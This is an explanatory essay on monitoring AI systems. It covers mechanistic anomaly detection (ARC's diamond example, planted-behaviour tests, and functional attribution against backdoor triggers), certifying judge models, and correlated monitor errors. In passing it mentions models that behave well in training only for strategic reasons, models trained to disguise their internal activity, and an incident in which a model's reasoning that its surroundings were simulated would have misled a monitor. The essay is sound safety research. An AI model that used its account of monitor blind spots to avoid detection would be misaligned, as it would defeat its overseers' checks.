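If a model's account of its situation can be biased, an alarm could respond to the model's internal workings instead. Paul Christiano proposed this in 2022 in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

In Christiano's example, an AI model predicts what security cameras will show in a vault that holds a diamond. In the training cases, the cameras show the diamond because it is there. Later, the model predicts the same picture when a thief will swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the cameras. The picture is normal, but the model predicts it for a different reason. A detector that could find the normal reason and check whether it accounts for the new prediction would raise an alarm, even if nobody had listed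 the ways to fool a camera.

This differs from ordinary novelty detection because an input can raise an alarm without looking strange. An unusual input also needs no alarm if the model handles it in its usual way. For example, a delivery robot would drive on through its first street market if its model used the same mechanisms there as on any busy street.

The proposal needs a way to decide which reasons are normal. Suppose the delivery robot reports "delivered" when its hatch has opened and its load sensor reads zero. In the training data, the customer took the meal in 97% of these cases, a neighbour collected it for the customer in 2.5%, and the sensor had failed in 0.5%. The designers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad ones account for at most a fraction ε of the cases. They therefore treat any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the cases as a candidate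 for the complete set of good reasons. The alarm sounds if at least one candidate leaves out the reason behind the new report.

If ε is 1%, a set must cover at least 99%. The customer and the neighbour together cover 99.5%, and this set leaves out sensor failures, so a failure raises an alarm. A neighbour's collection doesn't raise one, because no set without the neighbour covers 99%. If the designers choose 3% instead, the customer and the failed sensor together cover 97.5%, which is enough, so the robot raises a false alarm whenever a neighbour collects a meal.

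Suppose a hotel porter starts collecting meals for guests. This is harmless, but it accounts for none of the training cases, so it sets off the detector just as a new kind of sensor fault would. Christiano acknowledges this problem. If nobody tried to steal the diamond during training, and the AI later stops a thief with a clever defence, the detector may flag the defence as readily as it would flag tampering. The detector now flags unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs, but somebody still has to decide which unusual reasons matter.

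He suggests a partial remedy with two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. If the AI defends the diamond, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is safe. If a thief tampers with both, that shared cause is missing. A detector that traced the readings back to their first shared cause might accept the defence and flag the tampering. For the porter, the second sensor could be a message from the guest confirming that the meal arrived. The designers must still choose sensors whose shared cause is the thing they care about.

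All this depends on a precise definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have in 2022. A later account of ARC's research describes a different method that ARC hoped to develop, which would detect structure as training adds it to a model and use that structure to estimate the model's behaviour. The 2022 proposal also might not cover an agent that behaved well in training only because doing so served some other aim, since it might later misbehave for the same underlying reason. Christiano hopes that honest and strategic answers would still differ inside the model, because they vary with different things.

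### Tests with planted behaviour

Researchers can't easily obtain a model that deceives people of its own accord, so they test detectors on odd behaviour they have planted. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another. Their detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with names from the first group, then had to pick out prompts with names from the second group among harder questions.

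On arithmetic, the best detectors were perfect or nearly perfect. On other tasks, the results depended on the model. For questions about city populations, the best detector had an AUROC of 0.987 with Mistral 7B but only 0.581 with Llama 3.1 8B, although Llama had learned the odd behaviour. No detector worked well for every task and both models.

An earlier version of the test used one name for each behaviour, Alice and Bob, and a detector could do well just by noticing that the prompt didn't mention Alice. When Johnston and colleagues used more names, detection became harder on most tasks, so some of the apparent success had come from detecting an irrelevant novelty. The detectors also did about as well on questions where both rules gave the same answer, so an operator who cared only about wrong answers would have received many alarms about correct answers.

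*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes a more recent method that has done better. The method starts with trusted examples that the model is known to handle normally. It makes many small random changes to the model's internal settings, called weights, and records how each change affects the model's error on every example. The errors on inputs that depend on the same mechanism should rise and fall together.

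Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes, but someone has also trained it to answer "aeroplane" whenever a small checkerboard appears in the picture. The table shows invented effects of five changes to its weights. For each new picture, the error is measured against the classifier's original answer.

| Picture | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Change 5 | Correlation with the trusted picture |
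|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted aeroplane | +2 | −1 | +1 | −2 | 0 | |
| New aeroplane | +3 | −1 | +1 | −3 | 0 | 0.99 |
| Dog with a checkerboard | +1 | +2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −0.10 |

The classifier answers "aeroplane" for all three, but the last answer has little in common with the trusted one, so the detector raises an alarm.

Keenan and colleagues report AUROCs of at least 0.98 for detecting several kinds of planted behaviour in language models, including some in models trained to disguise their internal activity. These results are impressive, but rare dangers would still be a problem. Under the bell-curve assumption used earlier, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 catches about 72% of anomalies at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but about 9% at a rate of 0.001%.

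The evidence is also mostly about hidden triggers. Keenan and colleagues explain their success by the fact that a hidden mechanism must leave normal behaviour unaffected, or ordinary testing would expose it. It therefore tends to use parts of the model that normal behaviour doesn't depend on. But a robot that drives into wet cement may be using its normal mechanism for recognising pavement, in which case its output has the usual cause and the detector doesn't flag it. Keenan and colleagues report that the method can also detect out-of-distribution images, but they call this evidence preliminary.

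### Does the judge need a judge?

Like a skilled person, a pretrained model can stop the regress because its sense of what matters comes from training, not from another detector above it. It is also the kind of general component that Fodor's argument led to, which raises the question of why designers don't let it run the whole system.

For robots, speed and cost are reasons to keep the large model separate from the system that acts. A large model may take seconds to reply, so a company might use a fast, narrow system for driving and consult the large model only when something looks odd. These reasons are weaker for software agents, because the agent is often a large language model already. A judge of the same kind may have no knowledge that the agent lacks, and the incidents at Anthropic show that the agent's knowledge may not be enough.

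An unchecked judge can work well, but an operator needs some reason to trust it. Oka's study had this problem on a small scale, since GPT-4o marked the answers and nobody had established how well it marked. Adding another model to check the marking would have raised the same doubt about that model. People can end the regress by comparing the judge's answers with their own on a set of test cases. To be 95% sure that a judge misses fewer than 1% of dangerous cases, they would need to test it on about 300 dangerous cases and find no misses.

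Somebody would already have recognised those 300 cases as dangerous. The test would show how the judge handles them, and perhaps similar cases, but not how it handles a danger that nobody had thought of. Premise 4 therefore still applies, because nobody can certify the judge for unforeseen situations.

### Errors in common

A judge that makes mistakes can still be useful if it makes different mistakes from the system it monitors. Suppose the system and the judge each miss 10% of dangers. If their misses are independent, both miss only 1%. If the misses always coincide, the judge adds nothing. In general, when each misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

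p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation between misses | Dangers that both miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% |
| 0.9 | 9.1% |
| 1 | 10% |

Partial independence therefore helps, since a correlation of 0.5 still cuts misses almost by half. But an operator who assumed full independence would expect a miss rate of 1%, when the actual rate would be more than five times that.

Monitors that work on different principles can complement each other. The language model used by Elhafsi and colleagues caught far more strange scenes than SCOD did. But when the car's object detector made a mistake, the language model warned only 9% of the time and SCOD 80% of the time, with false-alarm rates of 42% and 46% respectively. The language model received only the mistaken description, so it could not tell that the description was wrong. Using both monitors would cover both kinds of failure but raise more false alarms.

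Detectors that use the same internal information tend to succeed and fail together. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across tasks and model layers, and found correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 between the results of different methods based on the models' internal activity. A method that estimated how much each part of a model contributed to the answer was less similar, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining the two types brought no improvement. Although these correlations are based on overall scores for each task rather than individual mistakes, they suggest that adding another detector of the same type seldom helps.

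Complete separation has a disadvantage too. *RangeAD* (2026) points out that the situations a separate detector classifies as normal may not match those the main model can handle. It proposes instead to check whether the main model's own artificial neurons stay within their usual ranges. This reduces the mismatch and takes little computing time, but the detector then shares the main model's blind spots.

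Errors can also spread through what a judge reads. Anthropic tested several monitors on records of its incidents. A monitor that read the first model's written reasoning would have missed that model's incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the surroundings were simulated. It caught the other incidents, and newer monitors that can block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. The fresh copies had the same weights as the model in the incident, but they interpreted the evidence better when they received it without the earlier context. Designers may therefore be able to make a judge more independent by withholding the system's reasoning, even if both are the same model.

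Withholding context can also cause false alarms, because context sometimes shows that a strange scene is harmless. Suppose a delivery robot reaches a police cordon that is part of a film set. A judge that has only the camera image will probably stop the robot. If the judge is also given the robot's conclusion that this is a film set, it may let the robot through, but it may do the same when the robot mistakes a real police operation for a film set.
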